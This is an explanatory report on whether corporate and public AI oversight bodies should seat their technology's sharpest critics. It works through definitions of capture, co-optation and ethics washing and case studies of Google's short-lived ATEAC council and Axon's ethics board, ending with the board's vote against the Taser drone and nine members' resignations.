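# Should AI oversight bodies include the technology's sharpest critics?

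## What is an AI oversight body, and who counts as a sharp critic?

An AI oversight body is a board or committee that reviews or advises on how an organisation builds or uses artificial intelligence (AI). Google, Meta, Microsoft and the police-equipment maker Axon have each set one up, and so have governments and the United Nations. The hardest decision in choosing members is whether to include the sharpest critics, who think that the technology, or the company behind it, does serious harm. Supporters of seating them expect closer scrutiny and more public trust, while opponents expect deadlock and resignations. Some critics decline a seat because they expect to be included only for appearance.

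People disagree about this partly because they use terms loosely. "Ethics board" can mean a group with the power to overrule a company or one that meets four times a year to give opinions, and "critic" covers people with quite different complaints.

### What the bodies can do

Most corporate oversight bodies are advisory boards, whose conclusions the company is free to reject. Google announced one, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), in March 2019 and closed it nine days later. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, described the council's task as "providing diverse perspectives to inform our work", wording that did not oblige Google to act on those perspectives.

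An advisory board still has some leverage. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that members can publish their conclusions or threaten to resign, and that employees and shareholders may support them. A duty to respond adds to this leverage by requiring the organisation to answer a body's recommendations publicly, usually by a deadline, even if it rejects them.

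A panel that makes binding rulings has more power over a smaller area. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, can overrule the company about whether a post stays on Facebook or Instagram. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, it was the only ethics board whose decisions bound a company. They caution that this power rests on a contract, and that the worst legal consequence for a company that defies a ruling is liability for breach of contract.

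Governing boards have authority over management and can dismiss executives. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI, describes the committee as "supposedly" having an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release.

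Legislatures create public committees. In the United States, for example, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Such a committee may only be able to advise, but a company that dislikes its findings cannot close it.

Corporate bodies also differ in whether their members are employees. Employees know whom to ask and how the company works. But as Schuett and colleagues observe, management can disband an internal board at will, and its members have little protection if they argue for unwelcome measures. Outsiders, including critics, can speak more freely but usually know less, since they depend on public information and whatever the company chooses to share.

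### Four people who get called critics

In this report, a sharp critic is someone who publicly argues that a technology or its maker does serious harm and should be stopped or tightly restricted. Some critics object to a technology whoever sells it, as a campaigner for a ban on facial recognition does. Others object to a particular company, and might accept the same product from a different firm or from the same firm under different control. Not For Private Gain largely makes this second kind of objection to OpenAI, since it concerns who controls the company and for whose benefit. Reforms can satisfy critics of a company, but critics of a technology may accept nothing short of cancellation, so the two would make very different board members.

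Appointing a representative of an affected group to a board is not the same as appointing a critic. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards adequately represent historically marginalised communities, partly because AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most. But a resident of a heavily policed neighbourhood may want a new police technology, or want it with conditions, so it is wrong to assume that every such member is an opponent.

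Some people are controversial for their politics. Thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from ATEAC. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that they objected to her comments about transgender people and immigration. James did not join the council as an opponent of AI or of Google. Her views were arguably relevant to its work, since it was to consider facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and both can affect the people she had spoken about. Even so, a dispute over a member's general politics is poor evidence about what happens when a company appoints someone who wants its product stopped. Schuett and colleagues warn that "highly controversial candidates" may put off others and damage a board's credibility, but their example is sympathy with extreme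 political views, and the warning should not be extended to critics of the technology.

An adversarial member is someone an organisation appoints expecting them to contest its plans. A person can fill this role without being a sharp critic. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), to its board and its safety committee. It called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The Foundation was inviting disagreement, but from a former employee who takes catastrophic risk seriously rather than from someone who campaigns to shut the company down.

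### How oversight goes wrong

An oversight body is captured when it serves the interests of those it is meant to check. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, describes capture as regulators putting the interests of the industry they supervise, or other special interests, ahead of the public interest. Capture does not require bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes it to an industry having more resources than the diffuse public and more reason to use them, so that rules drift towards the industry's preferences over time. Fast-changing technology makes the drift worse because the regulator relies on the industry to explain the technology.

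A company's own oversight body starts out closer to capture than any regulator, since the company may choose its members, pay them and supply their information. Public bodies can face similar suspicion. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent United Nations panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties are a reason to examine a body's judgments more closely, but they do not prove that the judgments were biased.

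Co-optation means bringing opponents into an organisation in a way that quiets them without giving them power. A reference entry on *co-optation* traces the term to the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), where it names a way of managing opposition to keep an organisation stable. Selznick's usage is wider, because the outsiders may receive formal or informal power, and may receive it because they could threaten the organisation's goals. We therefore need to find out what a seat lets a critic do.

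Ethics washing is the use of ethics bodies or principles to improve an image or delay regulation without changing conduct. According to an ethnography quoted in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), people at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics washing as treating ethics as a reputational asset when it should be a binding constraint. The charge can be made too easily, because the members of a weak board may still be right in their arguments. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), Elettra Bietti warns of an opposite error, "ethics bashing", which includes equating serious moral argument with the politics of corporate ethics boards.

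A body is gridlocked when its members cannot reach the votes or agreement its rules require for a decision. Whether critics cause gridlock depends heavily on those rules. On a board of eleven where six votes carry a motion, three opponents cannot block anything by themselves. If the rule is two-thirds of all members, a motion needs eight votes, so four opponents can stop it. If the rule is unanimity, one opponent is enough. Quorum rules, which set how many members must be present for a vote, can also let members block a decision by staying away. Schuett and colleagues note that a high quorum or majority requirement can bias a board towards inaction.

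The effect of gridlock also depends on the board's powers. Gridlock stops a product release if the company needs the board's approval, but if the company may proceed unless the board objects, gridlock lets the release go ahead and a divided board benefits management.

Legitimacy is the belief of affected people that a body has the right to judge and that its judgments deserve respect. People can hold this belief without agreeing with a particular judgment. A user who loses a case, for example, may still think the panel was entitled to decide it. The belief can also be mistaken. Many people may see a captured body as legitimate, which makes ethics washing worth the expense.

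### Voice, exit and loyalty

Members who object to what an organisation is doing can stay and argue or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When members leave, the organisation can see that something is wrong, but members who stay and argue can also explain what it is. Hirschman thought the two responses often work against each other, because people who can leave easily have less reason to stay and complain.

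His example was a state school in decline. The parents who care most about quality notice first and move their children to private schools. They could have explained exactly where the school was failing, so the school loses its best critics and keeps getting worse. Similarly, if the most demanding members of an oversight body resign early, the remaining group may be quieter, more agreeable and less useful.

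Yet the possibility of exit can strengthen voice. A manager is more likely to take a complaint seriously from someone whose departure would hurt the organisation than from someone who will stay whatever happens. In later game-theoretic versions of Hirschman's argument, a government avoids a policy its citizens oppose when they have a credible option to leave and the government depends on keeping them. Both conditions apply to boards too. The member must be able to leave, which is harder if the post brings a large salary or much prestige, and the organisation must have something to lose, such as the credit it gains from the member's name. A company that no longer cares about that credit can let the member leave without addressing the complaint.

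Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is the attachment that keeps people from leaving when they could. It gives their arguments time to work. If they are too loyal, however, their threats to leave are not credible, and some of Hirschman's readers have added that loyal members may keep quiet.

A member who carries out a threat to resign generally loses the leverage it gave them, because they can no longer vote or see the documents. But exit and voice can also occur together. Hirschman later accepted that in East Germany in 1989, the mass departures had helped prompt those who stayed to protest. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board combined the two in 2022 when they resigned publicly over a plan for drones armed with Tasers.

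### The case for critics and the case against

The argument for seating critics is that they look for faults other members have no motive to find, and that their approval is more believable when they give it.

Some invented figures illustrate the second part. Suppose half of all products that come to a board are safe. A friendly reviewer approves 95 per cent of the safe ones and 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, so her approval raises the probability that a product is safe from 50 per cent to 54 (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.80). A critic who approves half of the safe products and 5 per cent of the unsafe ones raises it to 91 per cent (0.50 divided by 0.50 + 0.05). The critic's rejections, however, are less informative than the friendly reviewer's. A product that the critic rejects still has a 34 per cent chance of being safe, compared with 20 per cent for one that the friendly reviewer rejects.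 If a critic rejects everything, her decisions provide no information about which products are safe. This is a problem for the argument because the people whose approval would impress the public most are the least likely to give it, although they may still find the products' faults.

Opponents of seating critics predict deadlock and walkouts. They also worry about leaks, and that executives who expect to read their words in a newspaper will be less candid even if nobody leaks anything. Schuett and colleagues list ways a company can keep information from a board, including delaying it and burying the important point in a long document. A hostile member gives management a motive to use these tactics, so a board might get worse answers even though it has a sharper questioner.

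The remaining objection comes mostly from critics. Having a well-known opponent on an oversight body makes it look as if someone has scrutinised the product, whether or not anyone has, and a company can benefit from that impression while ignoring the opponent's advice. On this view, the credibility of a critic's approval, which supporters value, is also what makes the critic's name useful to such a company.

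### Why the cases are hard to compare

There are too few AI oversight boards to compare the success of those with critics against those without. Schuett and colleagues, who call the subject understudied, compare the sizes of only five AI ethics boards at four companies. Hardly any oversight body has included people who wanted its parent company's main products stopped. Companies choose whom to invite, and critics can decline, so those who serve are probably more patient with the company than those who stay away. Some companies don't try to include opponents at all. Business Insider reported that the product advisory group Meta announced in 2024 consisted of four technology executives.

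Relying on press reports distorts the sample further by overcounting collapses. A mass resignation makes the news, but a product that a company quietly drops after a private objection may leave no public trace.

The boards also differ in several ways. Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members, an annual budget of $20 million and the power to make binding decisions on individual cases. ATEAC had eight members, planned four meetings and had no binding power. If one lasted and the other did not, who sat on each board is only one possible reason, and probably not the main one.

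Oversight bodies can be compared, at least roughly, on four outcomes. One is whether the body led the organisation to do something it would not otherwise have done. Documents and timing can support such a claim, though the company may have planned the change anyway. Another is gridlock, which is shown by members failing to make a decision they wanted to make. A long argument that ended in a vote does not count as gridlock.

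Exits include resignations, removals and the closure of the whole body. They can be hard to interpret, because a resignation that forces a company to abandon a plan has achieved something that years of polite attendance might not. The last outcome is legitimacy. The organisation's own account of the trust it has earned is very weak evidence of this. Surveys of the people affected are better evidence, as is whether those who lost a ruling accepted it.

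## Why did Google's advisory council collapse before it met?

Google closed its external advisory council, ATEAC, before its first meeting, during a staff revolt over the appointment of Kay Coles James. Nobody can know whether the members would have agreed on anything, but the episode shows that an advisory body can lose the confidence of people it depends on before it starts work.

### From announcement to closure

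Google had been under pressure from its own staff for a year. *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) describes employee protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed images and could make drone strikes more accurate. Google said it would not renew the contract and released a set of AI principles in June 2018. Six months later, Google said it was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition product while it worked through technology and policy questions, and that it would create an external advisory group of experts from several disciplines.

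It announced the group on 26 March 2019. Walker named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing in Hong Kong
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath
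- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state

The first of their four meetings was due in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions.

Objections began the same day. PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019) quoted a tweet from the week before in which James wrote that the Equality Act, an anti-discrimination bill, "would open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". To people who had protested against Maven, Gibbens's appointment looked like a return to military work, because her company worked in defence and she had managed engineering for an Air Force drone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had also recently given people reason to doubt that it wanted outside scrutiny. According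 to The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019), Alphabet had just disbanded the independent review panel of DeepMind Health, its medical AI arm, shortly after the panel urged DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google.

On 30 March Acquisti announced that he would not join the council, saying only that he didn't believe this was "the right forum" for him. The petitioners later wrote that he had resigned "in the wake of the controversy". He did withdraw after the controversy began, but he never said that James was the reason.

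The petition appeared on 1 April. By 5.30 that afternoon, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the final version to 2,476 employees. The petition asked for James's removal and did not mention Gibbens, though *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019), a Vox article excerpted on the blog pbokelly, reported petitions against both. James and Gibbens were two of the three women on the council.

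Floridi commented publicly on 3 April. Business Insider reported that he had "personally recommended" that Google remove James. He had not known beforehand who the other members would be, but he did not resign. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council amid complaints* (2019) quotes a post in which he wrote that he wished Google had never asked James, but that since it had asked him too, he would work harder to support "the voice of reason and knowledge". He thought resigning might become the only solution if he made no difference, but saw no sense in doing it "before even trying". In Hirschman's terms, he chose voice, without ruling out the exit Acquisti had already chosen. He had experience of such advisory work, as Google had appointed him in 2014 to a council on the right to be forgotten.

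Floridi never got to try, because Google dismissed the whole council on 4 April. The petitioners had asked it to remove only one member. Google said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and that it was "going back to the drawing board" and would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Google did not explain why it closed the council instead of removing James. Perhaps keeping her would have prolonged the staff revolt and dropping her would have angered conservatives, so Google closed the council to avoid choosing. If so, it gained little. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (2019), James accused the company of surrendering to "the mentality of a rage mob" and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against regulation. Bryson was also angry. She had been waiting to see whether Google would defend the appointment or correct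 it, and had thought it "incredible" that the company might simply give up.

### Bryson's account of the selection

Bryson's *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* gives the fullest description of what Google wanted. After the closure, she asked her contacts at the company why they had picked her and what they thought she could have done. They said they wanted people who knew things Google didn't and who differed widely from one another. They also wanted members who were very likely to be forceful and critical, and who would say what they thought whatever the implications. But members also had to be able to listen, change their positions when they learned something new, and be cordial enough that everyone could be heard.

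According to Bryson, Google expected the council's members to contest its plans and had drafted a policy on facial recognition for them to examine. They were to spend an entire day of their first meeting on a "stress test" of the policy. Bryson intended to ask whether it covered other ways of identifying and profiling people, such as by their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, or how they hold a pen on a tablet. She thought the group might have reached a consensus that Google could act on. She argued that everyone would be less safe without the meeting, including the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked the council.

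Bryson's account deserves some weight, since she spoke to people at Google and asked specific questions. But she was a disappointed member relying on reasons that Google's staff gave her afterwards, and Google had published no selection criteria. She also acknowledged that the council was never meant to have executive control, and when someone on Twitter urged her on in March, she replied, "I doubt I can secure anything against a $1T company". When the council collapsed, the world lost one day of probably good criticism that had an unknown chance of changing the policy.

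She also insisted that ATEAC was a technology council, not an ethics board, so its members did not all need to know about ethics. That distinction is hard to maintain, because Google had introduced the council to complement how it put its AI principles into practice, and it called those principles an "ethical charter".

### Can a person's views disqualify them?

The first of the petitioners' two arguments was that a seat on the council gives legitimacy to its holder's views. In their letter, which Gizmodo reprinted in full, they wrote that by appointing James, Google "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that hers is a valid perspective to include in its decisions. This objection would apply even if Google ignored the council completely.

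Google could not easily deny that its choice of council members affected how people saw the company. On the day of the announcement, Bryson tweeted that Google had said it needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP" (the Republican Party). If James's presence could make Google's decisions more convincing to Republicans, transgender employees could also take it as a sign of how the company regarded them.

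The second argument concerned the quality of the advice. The letter pointed out that the harms of AI are unevenly distributed, citing systems that fail to recognise transgender people and systems that police and immigration authorities use for surveillance. It argued that someone who does not regard these people's complaints as legitimate will not count the harms properly, and it called for representatives of vulnerable communities to be "at the centre of decision-making". An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that James was more than a conservative voice and that she "denies trans people exist".

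James rejected this description. She wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family" and recalled that at 12 she had been one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. Had the council met, she said, her colleagues could have questioned her about any contradiction between this acceptance and her policy views. Bryson, who disagreed with James, had also favored discussion. She thought "bullying and shunning" solved nothing and planned to try to persuade James in the meetings. She later updated her post with a link to research on politically mixed groups.

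The petitioners' second argument is weaker than their first. James would have been one of eight people giving non-binding advice, with at least two colleagues ready to contradict her, so it is hard to see how she could have done much damage to a facial recognition policy. But the replies from Bryson and James do not really answer the first argument. A good discussion in a closed room would not satisfy an employee who objects to the invitation itself, and Google could have heard from conservatives without inviting James. Nobody tested whether staff would have accepted a Republican who had not made such statements, which would have helped distinguish an objection to James from an objection to conservatives.

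The petitioners objected to what they saw as hostility towards people the technology might harm, whereas campaigners against facial recognition often oppose the technology on behalf of those same people.

### Evidence about legitimacy

None of the biographies that Google (2019) published describes anyone who had campaigned to stop its products. James came closest to having a grievance against the company. She wrote that Heritage was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices in its search results, and that the invitation had reassured her. Her reassurance before the council had done any work hints at co-optation. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen James and Gibbens to appease its right-wing critics, noting that Google's chief executive was meeting President Trump at about the same time, but this evidence is all circumstantial.

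The case provides no evidence about gridlock. The council held no votes, and no one has described an agenda for it beyond its first meeting. Two members disagreed with Google, but about who should belong to the council.

The case is more informative about legitimacy, within limits. A large group of employees, some of them from the communities in question, rejected the council's right to advise on harms to those communities solely because of who its members were. These employees were not a random sample of Google's staff, let alone of the public, and a survey might have found that most people had no opinion. They mattered because Google depends on their labour and had already given way to them over Maven. Although they had no seat on the council, they were the strongest check on Google that week, and Os Keyes, a researcher who had signed the petition, concluded that "direct organizing works".

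### Would a different procedure have saved it?

Everything here is conjecture. Days after the council closed, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* collected proposals from about a dozen experts. They had the benefit of hindsight, and some had signed the petition.

Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, wanted companies to publish their criteria for choosing members. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought that the discussion "might have been different" had Google explained itself. Published criteria would have answered Bryson's complaint that the company could not account for its choices, but they probably would not have stopped the petition. According to the letter, the person who took credit for appointing James had already defended her as a source of "diversity of thought", and the petitioners said this weaponised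 the language of diversity. Publishing a wish for members who spoke without regard to political correctness might have made matters worse.

Consulting staff looks more promising. Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Kowitt that employees had been asking the company to involve marginalised people and employees in its discussions of AI. Objections to James appeared within hours of her name becoming public, so even a brief private consultation would very likely have revealed them while Google could still change the list without humiliating anyone. Telling the members about one another would have been even easier, and Floridi might then have made his recommendation before the announcement. But if employees can in effect veto members, a council may end up reflecting the politics of the workforce, and Google would have lost the Republican audience it apparently wanted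 to reach.

Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness argued that a council like this needs the authority to reject projects. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), proposed a milder requirement that Google respond to the board's specific recommendations and give its reasons. Either change would have weakened the charge that ATEAC was public relations, and might have given Google a reason to defend it. But more power would also have made James's seat matter more, so the same eight members would probably have provoked a bigger revolt. Gregory addressed that problem more directly by suggesting that the council base its work on international human rights law and exclude anyone with a record of discrimination. People would still argue over whose record counts, but they could do so before Google invited anyone.

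### Outside advice at Google since 2019

Google's own documents describe a move from a standing panel to specialists consulted on particular tasks. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) mentions gathering feedback from external experts, policymakers and civil society. Google hired the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights effects of a tool that recognises celebrities in images and video, and published a summary when it announced the tool in October 2019. So outsiders examined at least one of its facial recognition products within about six months of ATEAC's closure, though this was a narrower job than testing the whole policy. Google also kept to its decision not to release a general-purpose facial recognition product, and restated it in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021).

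Google kept the decisions inside the company. In describing its review process, it said that a council of senior executives decides cases that might affect several products, and that reviewers consult "trusted external advisors" if necessary. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) listed three pillars of governance: the principles, staff education, and internal structures such as ethics reviews and executive accountability.

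By 2026 the outsiders were mostly technical testers. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the company gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its Gemini 3 model and obtained independent assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. It also describes an AGI Futures Council of Google's senior managers and Alphabet board members, which advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. In a separate document on the OECD's AI transparency site, Google wrote that it "may use additional external evaluators" where it needs their expertise, so the decision remains with the company.

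These testers can probably learn more about a model than eight advisers could in four meetings, because they get to use it. But they test what a system can do, while the policy ATEAC was due to discuss required a judgment about which uses of facial recognition are acceptable. Google's documents leave such judgments to its own reviewers and executives.

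## What did Axon's ethics board achieve before nine members resigned?

Unlike Google's council, which never met, Axon's ethics board worked for four years, so its advice can be compared with what the company did. Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest producer of police body cameras in the United States. It set up the board in 2018 to advise on policing products that use AI, and changed several of them because of the board's advice. In 2022 the board voted against a drone armed with a Taser. Axon announced one anyway, and nine members resigned.

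### Who joined and who refused

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists eleven members, among them lawyers, technologists and people from law enforcement. Walter McNeil was a Florida sheriff and, as Police Magazine noted, a former president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Mecole Jordan was a community organiser in Chicago. Barry Friedman, who later chaired the board, was a law professor at New York University and ran its Policing Project, a centre that works to make police accountable.

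Axon picked the first members, consulting some of them. Those members then suggested others, whom the existing board ratified, so the company gave up part of its control over who joined. The members still thought the board should have been more diverse, and counted only "at least one member from affected communities".

Axon had tried to recruit more critics. It invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, and most of them declined. In April 2018, 42 such groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, signed The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board regarding Ethical Product Development*, which set out four demands:

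- The board should declare some products unethical under any conditions, above all real-time face recognition on body cameras.
- It should centre its work on people from the most heavily policed communities, including survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence. Without them, the groups wrote, the process would "have no legitimacy".
- Axon should limit what police could do with its products, for example through contracts that let it take a product back.
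- The board should review all of Axon's digital products, whether or not they used AI.

Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, replied the next month in an NPR interview, *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018). He agreed "philosophically" with the issues the groups had raised, but thought it "counterproductive to say that a technology is unethical and should never be developed". Smith wanted critics to discuss how Axon might build a technology safely, while the groups wanted Axon to agree first not to build it.

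Critics often refuse such seats because they fear co-optation, but the board recorded that some of those invited also objected to signing a non-disclosure agreement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, signed the letter, yet two of its staff served on the board. Jeremy Gillula was a founding member, and Jennifer Lynch, EFF's surveillance litigation director, served later in what EFF (2022) called "her personal capacity". EFF could therefore criticise Axon in public while someone who worked there heard about the company's plans in private.

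The groups that stayed outside also had some influence on the board's work. Board members printed the letter in their first report and wrote that they had tried to address the concerns in it as far as they could. But because so many invited advocates declined, the Axon case mostly shows what adversarial members can do and is weaker evidence about sharp critics who want a product banned.

### How the board worked

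At their first meeting, the members established operating principles in the form of promises from Axon to the board. When Axon was considering a technology with substantial ethical risks, it would give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons. It would also consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and would explain how its algorithms worked and what data it had trained them on.

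The non-disclosure agreements required members to keep quiet about a product while Axon was developing it, but they could discuss it freely once the company had made it public. This arrangement got members candid answers from engineers, and they reported in 2019 that Axon had never failed to supply information they asked for. Information about products that Axon dropped stayed confidential, so outsiders can't count the board's successes properly.

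Employees could take ethical worries to either of two ombudspeople, an Axon employee outside the AI team's chain of command or Tracy Ann Kosa, a board member.

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting. With two meetings a year, that came to $15,000, which some members declined or gave to charity. The company also paid the Policing Project $20,000 towards staffing the board and preparing its report. The members' pay was modest for a law professor or a retired police chief, so they could resign, or "exit" in Hirschman's terms, without losing much, though money from the company under review is still a fair reason for suspicion.

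At early meetings, Axon disclosed so much in its presentations that they left little time for discussion, and in one case members learned about a product shortly before they were due to discuss it. Members saw no ill intent in this, but they complained, and Axon began sending briefings in advance, often as short videos, and scheduling meetings to fit its development timelines.

### What Axon changed

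The board's best-known success concerned face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. Members worked through three uses that they expected to be less controversial: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. Each proved harder than it looked. Most open warrants, for example, are for minor offences, so police could easily end up using a system meant for catching violent fugitives to stop people with unpaid fines.

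In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras and made more errors on women and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

The promise required little change from Axon at the time, since the company had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. It was also narrower than the 42 groups wanted. They had argued that no safeguard could make real-time face recognition acceptable on a body camera, but the board left that question open and said it would reconsider if the technology became accurate and worked equally well for everyone. Still, Axon had publicly given up an obvious next feature for one of its main products.

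With licence plate readers, by contrast, the board improved a product without stopping it. The board had already published 15 recommendations on the technology when Axon announced Fleet 3, a camera system for police cars and the company's first product to read plates automatically. The board updated its advice, and after several meetings Axon agreed to adopt "nearly all" of it, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*.

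The board also objected to a tool that let the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence through Axon Citizen, an online platform. Members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing. The 42 groups had named Axon Citizen in 2018 as a product that could amplify racial bias, so the board was acting on a concern that its critics had raised. The Policing Project's two accounts of that year's work differ on how far Axon retreated. Its update says that the company disconnected the tool from Axon Citizen, but its *Axon AI Ethics Board 2020 End of Year Report* says that Axon discontinued the tool.

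Axon also trained its employees on implicit bias at the board's suggestion. Members argued for years that Axon's real customers were the communities that police serve. In response, the company created a coalition of community leaders to advise its product teams and hired a vice president of community impact from the Policing Project.

Almost all of this record comes from the board or from the Policing Project, which staffed it, and both had reason to think well of their own work. The members who resigned in 2022 had no wish to flatter Axon, but they repeated the main claims in their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022). They credited the board with keeping face recognition out of Axon's products and getting the social media tool withdrawn. They also said that Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions", without naming any. The phrase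 "nearly all" implies that Axon did not adopt at least one of the board's recommendations about Fleet 3. The public record shows no larger defeat before the drone, though the confidentiality rules could be hiding some.

### A year on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot, a project called ION. The fullest account of what followed is *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report that the nine resigning members wrote with the Policing Project.

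The argument for ION was that a Taser on a drone might let officers stop an armed suspect without killing anyone or risking their own lives. A Taser works at up to 25 feet, and officers usually have to be closer than that to hit their target reliably. If the suspect has a weapon, officers may instead use a gun, which works from further away. Police in the United States had shot and killed more than a thousand people over the previous year.

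Several members thought some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests and patrolling the border, were not worth discussing. The board therefore considered only the use it found most persuasive, which was as a substitute for firearms when getting close would endanger an officer. Members first designed the safest pilot programme they could, then voted on whether Axon should run it.

The safeguards would require a human to decide on every shot and keep the weapon locked until a supervisor had confirmed that firing complied with the law and the agency's policy. Axon would be able to disable the drones of any police force that misused them. All but one of the members also wanted a legislature to authorise the drones before a police force could use them.

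Members also asked whether giving police Tasers reduces violence. Axon agreed to pay for a social scientist to review the research, but only three studies addressed cause and effect. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force 10 per cent more often overall and used their guns no less often, though the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. In a British study, the use of force was 23 per cent higher on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for Tasers. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

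In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four in favour thought the safeguards reduced the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given how many lives might be saved. The majority accepted that the benefit could be real and that Axon was willing to adopt the safeguards, but they doubted the police. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Many don't enforce their own rules, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. The pilot might go well in a carefully chosen city, but Axon would then want to sell the product to other agencies.

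This was a disagreement about institutions, and no change to the drone could have settled it. Critics of the majority could fairly say that the same reasoning would rule out almost any new police weapon, including some that would save lives. But the eight rejected the idea only after spending a year designing the version most likely to win their approval. The board had also supported other Axon products, including software that blurs faces in body camera footage so that police can release it.

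The board did not deadlock over the drone, even though it included both police leaders and some of their critics. The whole board had agreed to its first report in 2019, and when members could not agree about the drone, they decided by a vote. Friedman called the meeting "easily our most fraught ever" in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. A year is a long time to wait for advice, though Axon had no duty to wait for it.

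### From the vote to the resignations

Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 31 May, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones and would present them as an answer to school shootings. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency meeting that night and repeatedly urged the company not to proceed.

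Smith announced the plan on Thursday 2 June. Schools would keep the drones in their ceilings, and a remote pilot, guided by cameras around the building, would fly one at an attacker. Axon's press release mentioned the board's earlier opposition about 1,200 words down. Later that day, after a wave of criticism, the company tweeted the board's full response. In a passage Techdirt quoted, the members said they had disagreed about drones for police but were unanimously concerned about how Axon had handled the idea of drones in classrooms.

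They had practical objections too. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and they shut themselves in rooms that a drone can't enter. Axon proposed cutting openings in the doors. The plan also depended on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

Whether Axon broke its word depends partly on which promise is considered. Smith said on Reddit that the drone was at the idea phase and that the board would "have a say", which might satisfy Axon's promise to consult the board before launching a product. But Axon had also promised to let the board discuss risky technologies while the company was still considering them. The board had mentioned school shootings only briefly as a possible use and had never evaluated that use. Axon gave it two days' notice of the public announcement, which left little opportunity to do so.

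The members were at first unsure about leaving. Futurism reported that Danielle Citron, a law professor who had joined in 2020, asked, "If we all resign, then who's there?" By Monday 6 June, nine of the board's twelve members, including Citron, had published their resignation, writing that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

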